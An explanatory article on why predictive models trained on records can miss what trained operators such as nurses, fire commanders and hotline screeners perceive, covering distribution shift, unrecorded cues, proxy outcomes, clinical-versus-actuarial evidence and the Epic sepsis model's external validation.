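# The gap between AI training data and the on-the-spot judgment of trained operators

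## What is the gap between a model's training data and an operator's judgment?

The gap between AI training data and a trained operator's judgment is the difference between what a machine-learning model can learn from its records and what a trained person on the spot perceives and is trying to achieve. It matters wherever a model and a person work on the same case. Hospitals use software to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Child-protection agencies score calls to their hotlines, courts consult scores for the risk of reoffending, and armed forces use AI to help pick targets. Each setting also has an operator, a trained person such as a nurse, call screener, judge or targeting analyst, who makes the decision or answers for it.

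Most such scores come from supervised learning. Developers gather past cases, each with recorded inputs (X) and an outcome (Y), and a training procedure searches for a function that predicts Y well from X. In a hospital, X might include a patient's age, pulse and blood pressure, and Y might be whether the patient got worse within a day. The operator works from cues, which are anything about a case that the operator perceives and uses to judge it. Some cues are also in X. An unrecorded cue (U) is one that the model's inputs lack. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. A physician can notice a change in a patient's emotional state from how the patient looks and talks, and a hotline worker hears the caller, while the model has only administrative records.

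According to the same paper, a model may cope better than a person with the long streams of readings from a bedside monitor. The gap therefore means only that operators sometimes have something the model lacks, not that they judge better overall.

### Distribution shift, input shift and outcome shift

Models are trained on the assumption that they will be used on cases from the same population as their training examples. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) calls this assumption crucial. Distribution shift, often called dataset shift, is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. For example, when COVID-19 arrived, alerts from a widely used sepsis model jumped across 24 US hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led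 to spike*, although cancelled operations had left those hospitals with fewer patients.

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors, and either can change:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

$P(X)$ is how often each kind of recorded input occurs. A change in it is an input shift, or covariate shift in most of the literature. An input shift occurs when someone trains an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, then applies it to adults of all ages. $P(Y \mid X)$ is how likely each outcome is for a given input, and a change in it is an outcome shift, or concept shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses food stamps as an example. American states set different eligibility rules, so two households with identical recorded attributes can get different decisions if they live in different states.

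Definitions of "covariate shift" vary slightly. Dockès and colleagues use the term only when $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. Reddy and colleagues define it by the change in $P(X)$ alone, so it can occur with an outcome shift. The looser definition suits hospital records, where input and outcome shifts often occur together. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found both in twelve years of records from one American hospital and traced much of the change to the hospital's switch to a newer system of diagnosis codes. Several authors also list a "label shift", in which a disease becomes more common while its signs stay the same. By Bayes' rule, the same signs then indicate the disease more often, so a label shift is normally also an outcome shift, accompanied by some input shift.

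### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A model and an operator can part ways for quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs.

**Changed frequencies.** The training data contains every kind of case the model will face, but in different proportions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives an example from US census data, in which an employment model was trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under. These are easy cases because most of them are still in school, and the model was only 69% accurate on the general population. Giving more weight to the older people already in the sample raised accuracy to 80%. In a second version, the sample included no one over 25, so there was nothing to reweight. Improving the model required new cases from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. An operator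 looking at the cases could add little in either version, because the recorded inputs describe the new cases as well as they described the old ones.

**Unrecorded cues.** The training data may contain cases in exactly the right proportions, but X leaves out something that bears on the outcome. Data sets omit cues for many reasons. One, as Holstein and colleagues observe, is that people find it hard to record what they perceive in structured fields without losing the nuance that made it useful.

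A model can also predict something other than what the operator cares about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that matters to the human decision-maker, Y\*, from the proxy available in the data, Y. The standard example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted the cost of care (Y) as a proxy for medical need (Y\*). Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

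This gap is hard to spot because cost had looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. A developer who tests the model against recorded costs will find that it works. Giving the model every cue a physician has would not help, since it would then predict costs even better. Guerdan and colleagues mention that enrolling a patient in a treatment program may push costs up while the patient's health improves, so the proxy and the goal can even move in opposite directions. Replacing cost with a direct measure of illness would narrow the gap but not fully close it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the purpose of these programs as finding the patients who would benefit most from additional care, and some very sick patients may gain little from it.

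A disagreement between a nurse and a risk score could come from any of the three. The unrecorded cue needs the most explanation because people tend to classify it as distribution shift, although it isn't that on its own.

### A nurse on two wards

The numbers in this example are invented. A model predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate, and it receives only their vital signs: pulse, blood pressure, temperature and so on. Consider the patients whose vital signs are normal. On the ward that supplied the training data, 5% of them look grey and sweaty, and 40% of those deteriorate. Of the other 95%, only 2% do. Nobody writes down who looks grey. The model therefore sees one undifferentiated group, and the rate it learns for that group is a weighted average:

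$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.039$$

So every patient with normal vital signs gets a predicted risk of 3.9%. Now the hospital installs the model on another ward, which takes sicker patients. There 25% of those with normal vital signs look grey and sweaty. Greyness means what it meant before, with risks of 40% and 2%, but the average has moved:

$$0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.115$$

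The true rate is 11.5% and the model's output is still 3.9%.

| Per 1,000 patients with normal vital signs | Original ward | New ward |
|---|---|---|
| Grey and sweaty | 50 | 250 |
| Grey and sweaty, and deteriorate | 20 | 100 |
| Not grey and sweaty | 950 | 750 |
| Not grey and sweaty, and deteriorate | 19 | 15 |
| True rate of deterioration | 3.9% | 11.5% |
| Model's prediction | 3.9% | 3.9% |

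Both calculations are instances of one identity, in which the sum runs over the values u that the unrecorded cue can take:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, u)\,P(u \mid X)$$

A model with inputs X can learn only the left side. On the right, $P(Y \mid X, u)$ is the risk for a patient with these vital signs and this appearance, and $P(u \mid X)$ is how common the appearance is among patients with these vital signs.

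On the original ward there is no shift, because the patients come from the same population as the training data. The model's 3.9% is exactly right as the group's average, but each patient's risk is either 40% or 2%. If the staff can watch only 50 of the 1,000 patients closely, the model gives them no way to choose among patients with the same score. Picking 50 at random will include about two who deteriorate, while a nurse who picks the 50 grey patients will include about 20. This loss is present from the first day. More records from the same ward would only make the 3.9% more precise, and a better algorithm with the same inputs would produce the same number.

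On the new ward, the missing cue does produce a shift. $P(u \mid X)$ rose from 5% to 25%, which changed $P(Y \mid X)$ even though the illness stayed the same. If someone had recorded greyness, the same event would have been an input shift, with more patients of a kind already in the training data and a correct prediction for each. Whether a change in the world counts as an input shift or an outcome shift depends partly on what the records include.

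The inputs also look unchanged, which was not true of the sepsis alerts. A fixed model can only alert on a larger share of patients if its inputs have changed, so the jump in alerts in 2020 was a visible sign of a change. On the nurse's new ward, the vital signs look as normal as before, because the example assumes that greyness leaves no trace in them. Reddy and colleagues argue that an unrecorded variable usually influences both X and Y, in which case a change in its frequency will change the inputs as well. Real cues probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

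An unrecorded variable can cause the same problem even if it doesn't affect the outcome. In a simulation by Dockès and colleagues, a model estimates the volume of a tumour from a CT scan whose brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent, the substance that makes tissue show up. Few patients in the training data received a low dose, so a given brightness in training usually comes from a high dose and a smaller tumour. In a low-dose patient, the same brightness means a larger tumour, so the model's estimate is too small, for a reason that anyone who knew the dose could see.

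The closest parallel to the nurse's two wards in real data comes from Cai and colleagues, who trained an employment model on people in West Virginia and withheld their educational attainment. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When they restored the education column and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The experiment confirms that a missing cue can make a model less accurate in a new setting, here by nine percentage points. It also makes the remedy look easier than it would be for the nurse, because education was already in the census data, while nobody records how a patient looks from the doorway.

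It is less certain how much outcome shift comes about this way. Reddy and colleagues say that distribution shifts usually result from a change in the frequency of some unobserved variable. So much can count as such a variable, including a state's eligibility rules, that the claim is easier to accept but less informative. Cai and colleagues attribute outcome shifts to changes in measurement error and in people's behaviour, as well as to unrecorded factors. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes a narrower claim, that outcome shifts are prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables. Input shifts dominate in image recognition, because people who label a picture tend to agree about what is in it wherever it was taken. The narrower claim seems plausible, and it is the one that matters for operators because hospital, hotline and court records are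 largely tabular.

The example generously assumes that the nurse notices greyness reliably, that greyness separates 40% from 2%, and that she knows the model has no access to it. Call screeners in the interview studies that Holstein and colleagues cite were unsure what information their model had, which makes it hard to know whether the score already includes one's own observation or needs adjusting for it.

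### What "closing the gap" could mean

People who propose to close the gap may have any of three aims, and on the nurse's new ward, achieving one would not necessarily achieve the others.

The most modest goal is a correct average risk. Someone notices that 11.5% of these patients deteriorate and adjusts the model until it predicts 11.5%. This restores calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in its weakest form. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call this form mean calibration and place it at the bottom of a hierarchy in an abstract for the 2016 meeting *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. At the top is strong calibration, where the prediction is right for every combination of predictors, and which in the words of their title "occurs only in utopia". Even strong calibration would not help the nurse. With vital signs as the only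 predictors, 11.5% is the right figure for patients whose vital signs are normal, and the adjusted model still cannot tell a grey patient from a pink one.

The correct risk for each case is 40% for the grey patients and 2% for the rest. Assigning these risks requires the cue, which can come from a new input to the model or from the nurse. The risks are correct only relative to the available information. Some grey patients are surely in more danger than others, and a more experienced nurse or a blood test might separate them into higher-risk and lower-risk groups.

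The remaining aim is a better final decision, which more accurate risk estimates do not guarantee. Suppose the ward calls a doctor for any patient whose estimated risk is above 10%. The uncorrected model triggers no calls for patients with normal vital signs. The corrected model puts all 1,000 of these patients at 11.5%, so it triggers a call for each of them, including the 750 whose risk is 2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many doctors there are. A nurse going by appearance would call a doctor for 250 patients, including 100 of the 115 who will deteriorate.

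Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, argue that the usual accuracy measures leave out what matters most to patients, which is whether using the model improves their care. They cite a randomised trial in which software that interpreted recordings of the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. That result does not show why the software didn't help. It may have added nothing to what the staff already saw, or they may have seen its output and carried on as before. Decisions can also improve while the predictions stay wrong. A grey patient is better off if the nurse disregards the model's 3.9% and calls a doctor.

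## What do trained operators notice that the data leave out?

A nurse who calls a doctor for a grey patient might explain only that he didn't look right. Psychologists who study experienced people at work have heard such answers for decades, and the interview methods they developed to learn more have revealed many cues that nobody had written down. Older research compared experts with simple formulas and found that the experts mostly did worse than the formulas or only matched them, even when the experts had more information. Both findings are relevant to deciding how much weight to give an operator's disagreement with a model.

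### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 the US Army funded a study of how people make decisions under extreme time pressure. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. The incidents included 156 decision points, moments at which the officer could have done something else. At 127 of these, the officers recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for. They weighed options against each other at fewer than 12% of the decision points, whereas a standard decision model would have them list the options, score each one and pick the best. They made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute. In a later talk, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) recalled officers telling him that they never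 made decisions and simply followed procedures.

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. It has four steps:

1. The officer matches the scene to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many earlier fires. The match draws on what the officer perceives, on the goals of the moment and on causes, such as the way a building's layout channels a fire.
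2. The prototype supplies expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which cues to watch, and a typical action, often with a backup behind it.
3. If events violate the expectations, the officer looks for a different account of what is going on.
4. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out the typical action. An action that works in imagination goes ahead, one that nearly works gets adjusted, and one that fails gives way to the next in line.

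The officer takes the first workable action without ranking the alternatives. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) treats mentally rehearsing the action as a separate loop that experts don't always need.

One of the fires shows the third step. An officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and sprayed it with water, which had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

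A data set could include the temperature and noise level of that room and still omit the cue, which was the fire's abnormal response to something the officer had just done. The commander at a plastics factory fire also watched for a response to his own actions. He knew that if his hoses were reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. All roofs can feel spongy to people without much experience, so he went up to feel it himself, then ordered the crew off. A model that receives one snapshot of a case can do nothing equivalent to watching for the smoke to change or feeling the roof.

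The fourth step appears in a rescue from a highway overpass. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, and imagined the crew having to turn her over to attach it. That looked too dangerous, and the usual alternative, a strap, had the same problem. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with a single buckle, and called for one. He considered all three options in under a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slim, so she slipped through it and fell into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better.

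That near miss is a useful corrective, because Klein and colleagues say they were interested in how commanders decided, not in whether the decisions were correct. They also relied on the officers' memories, and when an officer could see no alternative to what he had done, they sometimes suggested one so that the moment would count as a decision point. The study is good evidence that experienced commanders work by recognition, but much weaker evidence that recognition beats some other way of deciding.

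### What neonatal nurses could see

The best evidence on nurses comes from neonatal intensive care. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. When the researchers took them through specific incidents, they described a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. For example, Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) explains that adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, while premature babies with one tend to become less so. An experienced nurse worries when a baby who has cried at every weighing one day doesn't cry. Crandall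 and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and created a training program for new staff.

The interview technique used in this work is the critical decision method. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) applied it to a different illness, necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. In an interview of up to two hours, each nurse described a real case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, and she and the interviewer drew up a timeline of it. The interviewer then went back through the timeline with her, asking what she had thought and suspected at each point. Afterwards the interviewer asked for two more cases, one in which her suspicion was wrong and one in which she blamed some other problem or missed the early signs.

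Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals and identified 117 moments when a nurse's view of the baby changed. When the nurses were only slightly concerned, the cues they mentioned most were a swelling belly (29% of such moments) and what they drew back from the stomach through the feeding tube (25%). Nearly all the early signs have harmless explanations when they occur alone, and most babies in intensive care show some of them at some point, so the nurses looked for combinations. One or two early bowel signs made them watch more closely. Two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, usually led them to call a doctor or the nurse in charge. The textbooks of the time listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones.

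A model could detect much of this, because nurses can measure a baby's belly and chart the result, and software can look for combinations of signs. The "look of the baby", another item on Militello's list, is harder to chart. Experienced nurses also judged every sign against what was normal for that infant. Militello was surprised to find few differences between nurses with many years in intensive care and those with one to three years, and suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies.

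Interviews like these can't show how often nurses are right, because nobody counted the babies who worried a nurse but turned out fine. To measure this, nurses have to record their concern before anyone knows the outcome. Hospital nurses did so in *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau and colleagues, 2019), and greater worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients on general wards in acute care hospitals* (Douw and colleagues, 2015), an earlier review of 18 studies, found that nurses could be worried with or without a change in the patient's vital signs.

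This makes the example of the grey patient more believable. But a worried nurse may be relying on the same monitor readings that the model uses, in which case her worry predicts deterioration without adding anything to those readings. She also acts on her worry, so if a study counts a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, her phone call can help produce the outcome she predicted.

### Cues that are not about how someone looks

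An operator can perceive greyness or a spongy roof directly, but recognizing that a baby has stopped crying at weighings requires knowing how that baby behaved before. A stranger would see only a quiet baby. Records sometimes contain the history a model would need, but the model may receive only the latest reading, or nobody may have thought ordinary crying worth noting.

Other cues concern relations between people. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who work with a risk score calculated from administrative records. The screeners consider what the caller alleges, which the score leaves out. They also consider who is calling and why, since a parent in a custody dispute may have a reason to exaggerate. The score predicts whether the authorities will place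 the child outside the home within two years, while the screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe now. The score therefore lacks cues that the screeners use and predicts only a proxy for the outcome that concerns them. The screeners may still misjudge callers, because a caller with a grudge can be telling the truth.

Organisational cues, such as who is on shift or which bed is free, work differently again. They may say nothing about how ill a patient is, yet they change what the staff should do. Suppose that a doctor's visit costs C, in whatever units the hospital uses to compare such things, and that a visit to a patient who is about to deteriorate is worth B. Calling the doctor makes sense when the patient's risk p satisfies

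$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

The 10% threshold on the nurse's ward implies that B is ten times C. At night, when one doctor covers several wards, each visit takes the doctor away from other patients. If that doubles C, the threshold rises to 20%. The corrected model gives every patient with normal vital signs on the new ward a risk of 11.5%, so it recommends 1,000 calls at the old threshold and none at the new one, although the patients are the same. The nurse still calls for the grey patients, whose risk is 40%. Hospitals keep staff rosters, so software could use this kind of cue if someone connected the two. It is often missing because the developers set out to predict illness and left the decision about calling to others.

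Moral cues are the hardest to treat as missing data. The standard example is the "naked soldier", which the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, recalled looking through a telescopic sight at a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) uses such cases to argue that a targeting system may correctly identify someone as an enemy combatant and still miss what would make an operator question whether to attack him.

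A camera would pick up the bath in this case, but adding it to the inputs would not improve the prediction that the man is an enemy soldier, because that prediction is already correct. The bath affects whether being an enemy soldier is enough to justify shooting him. Graves and his sergeant saw the same man and acted differently, and no later event could show which of them was right, so it is unclear how a developer would label the case in the data.

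Wood and Rebera go further, arguing that this sensitivity can't be codified at all. If it could, they say, it would probably be in the software already. This argument is weak because things that could be codified are sometimes left out. Nobody records greyness on the nurse's ward, though a tick-box would be enough, and a developer could write a rule about bathing soldiers. Their better argument is that nobody can train a system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, whereas people can be stopped short by something they weren't looking for. This gives a reason to expect that there will always be cases like the naked soldier that the existing rules don't cover. In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) similarly claims that the weak signals experts respond to in professional work are often absent from documents and task logs, but offers no data on how often this happens.

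### The sceptic's case

Operators have cues that models lack, but a sceptic can still doubt that these cues improve their judgments, and can cite about seventy years of evidence. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only a subset of the information that the clinicians had. The clinicians usually predicted less accurately even with these extra cues, some of which may have been unrecorded.

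Later work had similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8.

Inconsistency is a large part of the explanation. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In 1970 Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments to imitate how that person weighed the test scores. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that the clinician lacked, and its advantage was that it applied the same weights every time.

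The nurse's example assumed that she never misjudges greyness. Suppose instead that she spots 70% of the grey patients and wrongly sees greyness in 10% of the others, and that her mistakes are unrelated to who will deteriorate. On the original ward, out of 1,000 patients with normal vital signs, she now picks out 35 who are grey and 95 who are not. About 16 of these 130 deteriorate:

$$\frac{35 \times 0.40 + 95 \times 0.02}{130} \approx 0.12$$

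The patients she picks out have a 12% risk of deteriorating, compared with 40% if she could judge colour perfectly. Her judgment is still useful, since 12% is three times the ward's average for such patients. But if she believes that everyone who looks grey to her has a 40% risk, she is badly overconfident, and for every grey patient she finds, she will raise nearly three false alarms by misjudging colour.

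Meehl did allow for exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is a good reason to ignore the formula because anyone can verify it, because broken legs are too rare in past cases for the formula to account for them, and because we know without a study that the injury will almost certainly keep him at home.

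Operators who override a model often believe that they have found a broken leg, a rare and decisive fact that the model lacks. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) that people believe this far too often, and that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. Greyness is also a poor match for the broken leg. It is a matter of impression, it occurs in a quarter of the relevant patients on the new ward, and most grey patients don't deteriorate. It doesn't justify certainty, but it does justify a call to the doctor, because an unnecessary call does much less harm than a missed emergency.

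The sceptic's argument still has a gap. Most of these studies compared the accuracy of the clinician alone with that of the formula alone. An inconsistent clinician can be less accurate than the formula and still notice something that would improve its predictions. The nurse with imperfect eyesight is an example, but finding out whether real operators resemble her requires a statistical test on cases with known outcomes. The studies also don't test whether operators notice moral cues, because a study needs an agreed outcome to score accuracy.

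### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein documented its successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but they mostly agreed. They use Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. An intuition is therefore worth trusting only if there was something reliable to learn and the person had the chance to learn it.

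Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and the events that follow. The person must also have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A regular environment can still contain plenty of chance, and they count poker and warfare as examples. Correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, so confidence is not one of the conditions. Kahneman learned this while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could predict how each would do, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

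The conditions also help explain Meehl's results. Kahneman and Klein argue that the studies Grove and colleagues collected mostly involved noisy or very complex situations, where the available cues are weak. Formulas do well there because they pick up weak regularities and apply them consistently. The studies contain no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula detected. Formulas also need certain conditions, including an adequate list of variables and a low chance that circumstances will change, and the nurse's new ward meets neither of these two.

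Nurses and fire commanders do well at judging what will happen in the next few hours. A building shows signs before it collapses, a baby shows signs before an infection becomes obvious, and the commander or nurse soon learns whether the judgment was right. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on a 1992 review by Shanteau, list court judges among the professions with poor expert performance. Predicting reoffending would be hard to learn, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never discovers what he would have done outside. Hotline screeners are not on the list, but they seem to be in a similar position, because they may hear nothing more about a family after closing a case.

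Targeting analysts are harder to classify. Shanteau's review found real expertise in photo interpreters and poor performance in intelligence analysts, and targeting can involve both kinds of work. An analyst might reliably recognise a type of vehicle in an image and be no better than chance at guessing what the people in it intend. Shanteau also listed nurses and physicians among both the good and the poor performers. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. A job title is therefore a poor guide to expertise, which is better assessed for each kind of judgment.

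Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

Experts can fail even when the signs seem clear. Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that the main cause was lack of experience. Lack of timely information was a much less common cause. In a third group, the decision-maker had all the information but explained away each warning sign. This is a danger with a disease like necrotising enterocolitis, where nearly every early sign has an innocent explanation.

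An operator's experience is also a kind of training data, and it may not match the next case. One of the fires that Klein and colleagues studied was at an oil pumping station and took almost a week to contain. The local officers had seen nothing like it. They often had to compare options in groups instead of quickly recognizing what to do, and eventually they brought in consultants. The officers at least knew that their experience was not enough. A nurse who moves from an adult ward to neonatal intensive care may not realize this, because the babies show some of the signs she knows, and a few of those signs mean the opposite of what they mean in adults.

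## How do training data come to differ from what operators face?

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and bill for the treatment. Nearly every entry exists because a staff member did something. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that nobody will know a patient has a high white blood cell count, a common sign of infection, unless a doctor orders the test. A model trained on such records learns the staff's habits along with the patients' illnesses. Courts and armies keep records for other reasons, and their records leave out other things.

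### When the time of a test matters more than its result

Agniel and colleagues tried to measure how much of the information in hospital records comes from what staff decided to do. They checked which of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 were alive three years later. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they first looked only at whether a patient had had the test. For 233 of the tests, this alone was associated with survival. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die, but for 22 tests, including some that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were less likely to.

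They then built two simple models for each test, both of which received the patient's age, sex and race. One also used the test's result. The other instead used the hour and day of the order and, for patients who had had the test before, the time since the last one. The model that used timing predicted survival more accurately than the one that used the result for 118 of 174 tests.

The white blood cell count shows how this can happen. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about someone. Repeat tests followed the same pattern. The survival rate was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and above 95% for those with an abnormal count a year or more after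 theirs. Many early-morning tests come from patients who are already in hospital, but this explained only part of the effect.

The nurse's worry can therefore get into the records even if nobody writes it down. Agniel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. In the example of the grey patients, greyness was assumed to leave no trace in the data.

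Suppose instead that on the original ward the nurse orders a lactate test, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, for each of the 50 grey patients. If the model receives the order as an input, it can separate the patients with a 40% risk from those with a 2% risk without any information about their colour. The usual measure of such separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. With vital signs alone, every patient in the example has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. With the lactate order it rises, because 20 of the 39 patients who deteriorate have an order, compared with 30 of the 961 who don't:

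$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{39} - \frac{30}{961}\right) \approx 0.74$$

A developer who evaluates the model on old records will see a large improvement, but that improvement doesn't help the nurse, because a patient's score goes up only after she has ordered the test.

The improvement also depends on local habits. If the new ward orders a lactate test for every patient on arrival, the order no longer means that a nurse was worried. The model will then put all 1,000 patients with normal vital signs at 40%, when the true rate is 11.5%.

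Agniel and colleagues object to calling these effects noise and argue that models can make good use of them. That seems right for some purposes. A hospital predicting how many beds it will need next week can use a doctor's worry as readily as a blood result. But their argument is a poor one for a model that is supposed to warn the doctor.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection.

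The first large independent test came from the University of Michigan's hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At a score of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated in time, the group for whom it could be most useful.

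Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then examined how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after staff had begun to act (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

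| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on the scores that could have given staff new information. Its performance dropped most when Kamran and colleagues removed the scores produced after doctors ordered a blood culture, which they tend to do when their suspicion is strong.

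The loss of clues from staff doesn't explain the whole drop, because there is less information of any kind earlier in a stay, which makes prediction harder. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model over the same step, so more than half of the Epic model's loss might have happened even if orders had played no part. But nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's worry, so the simple model is an imperfect comparison.

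An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the same model helped patients in other clinical workflows. This doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because an alert that comes after the first blood test might still get a busy team to start antibiotics sooner. The model would then be a useful reminder, but not what people usually mean by early detection. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any faster when their hospital used the model.

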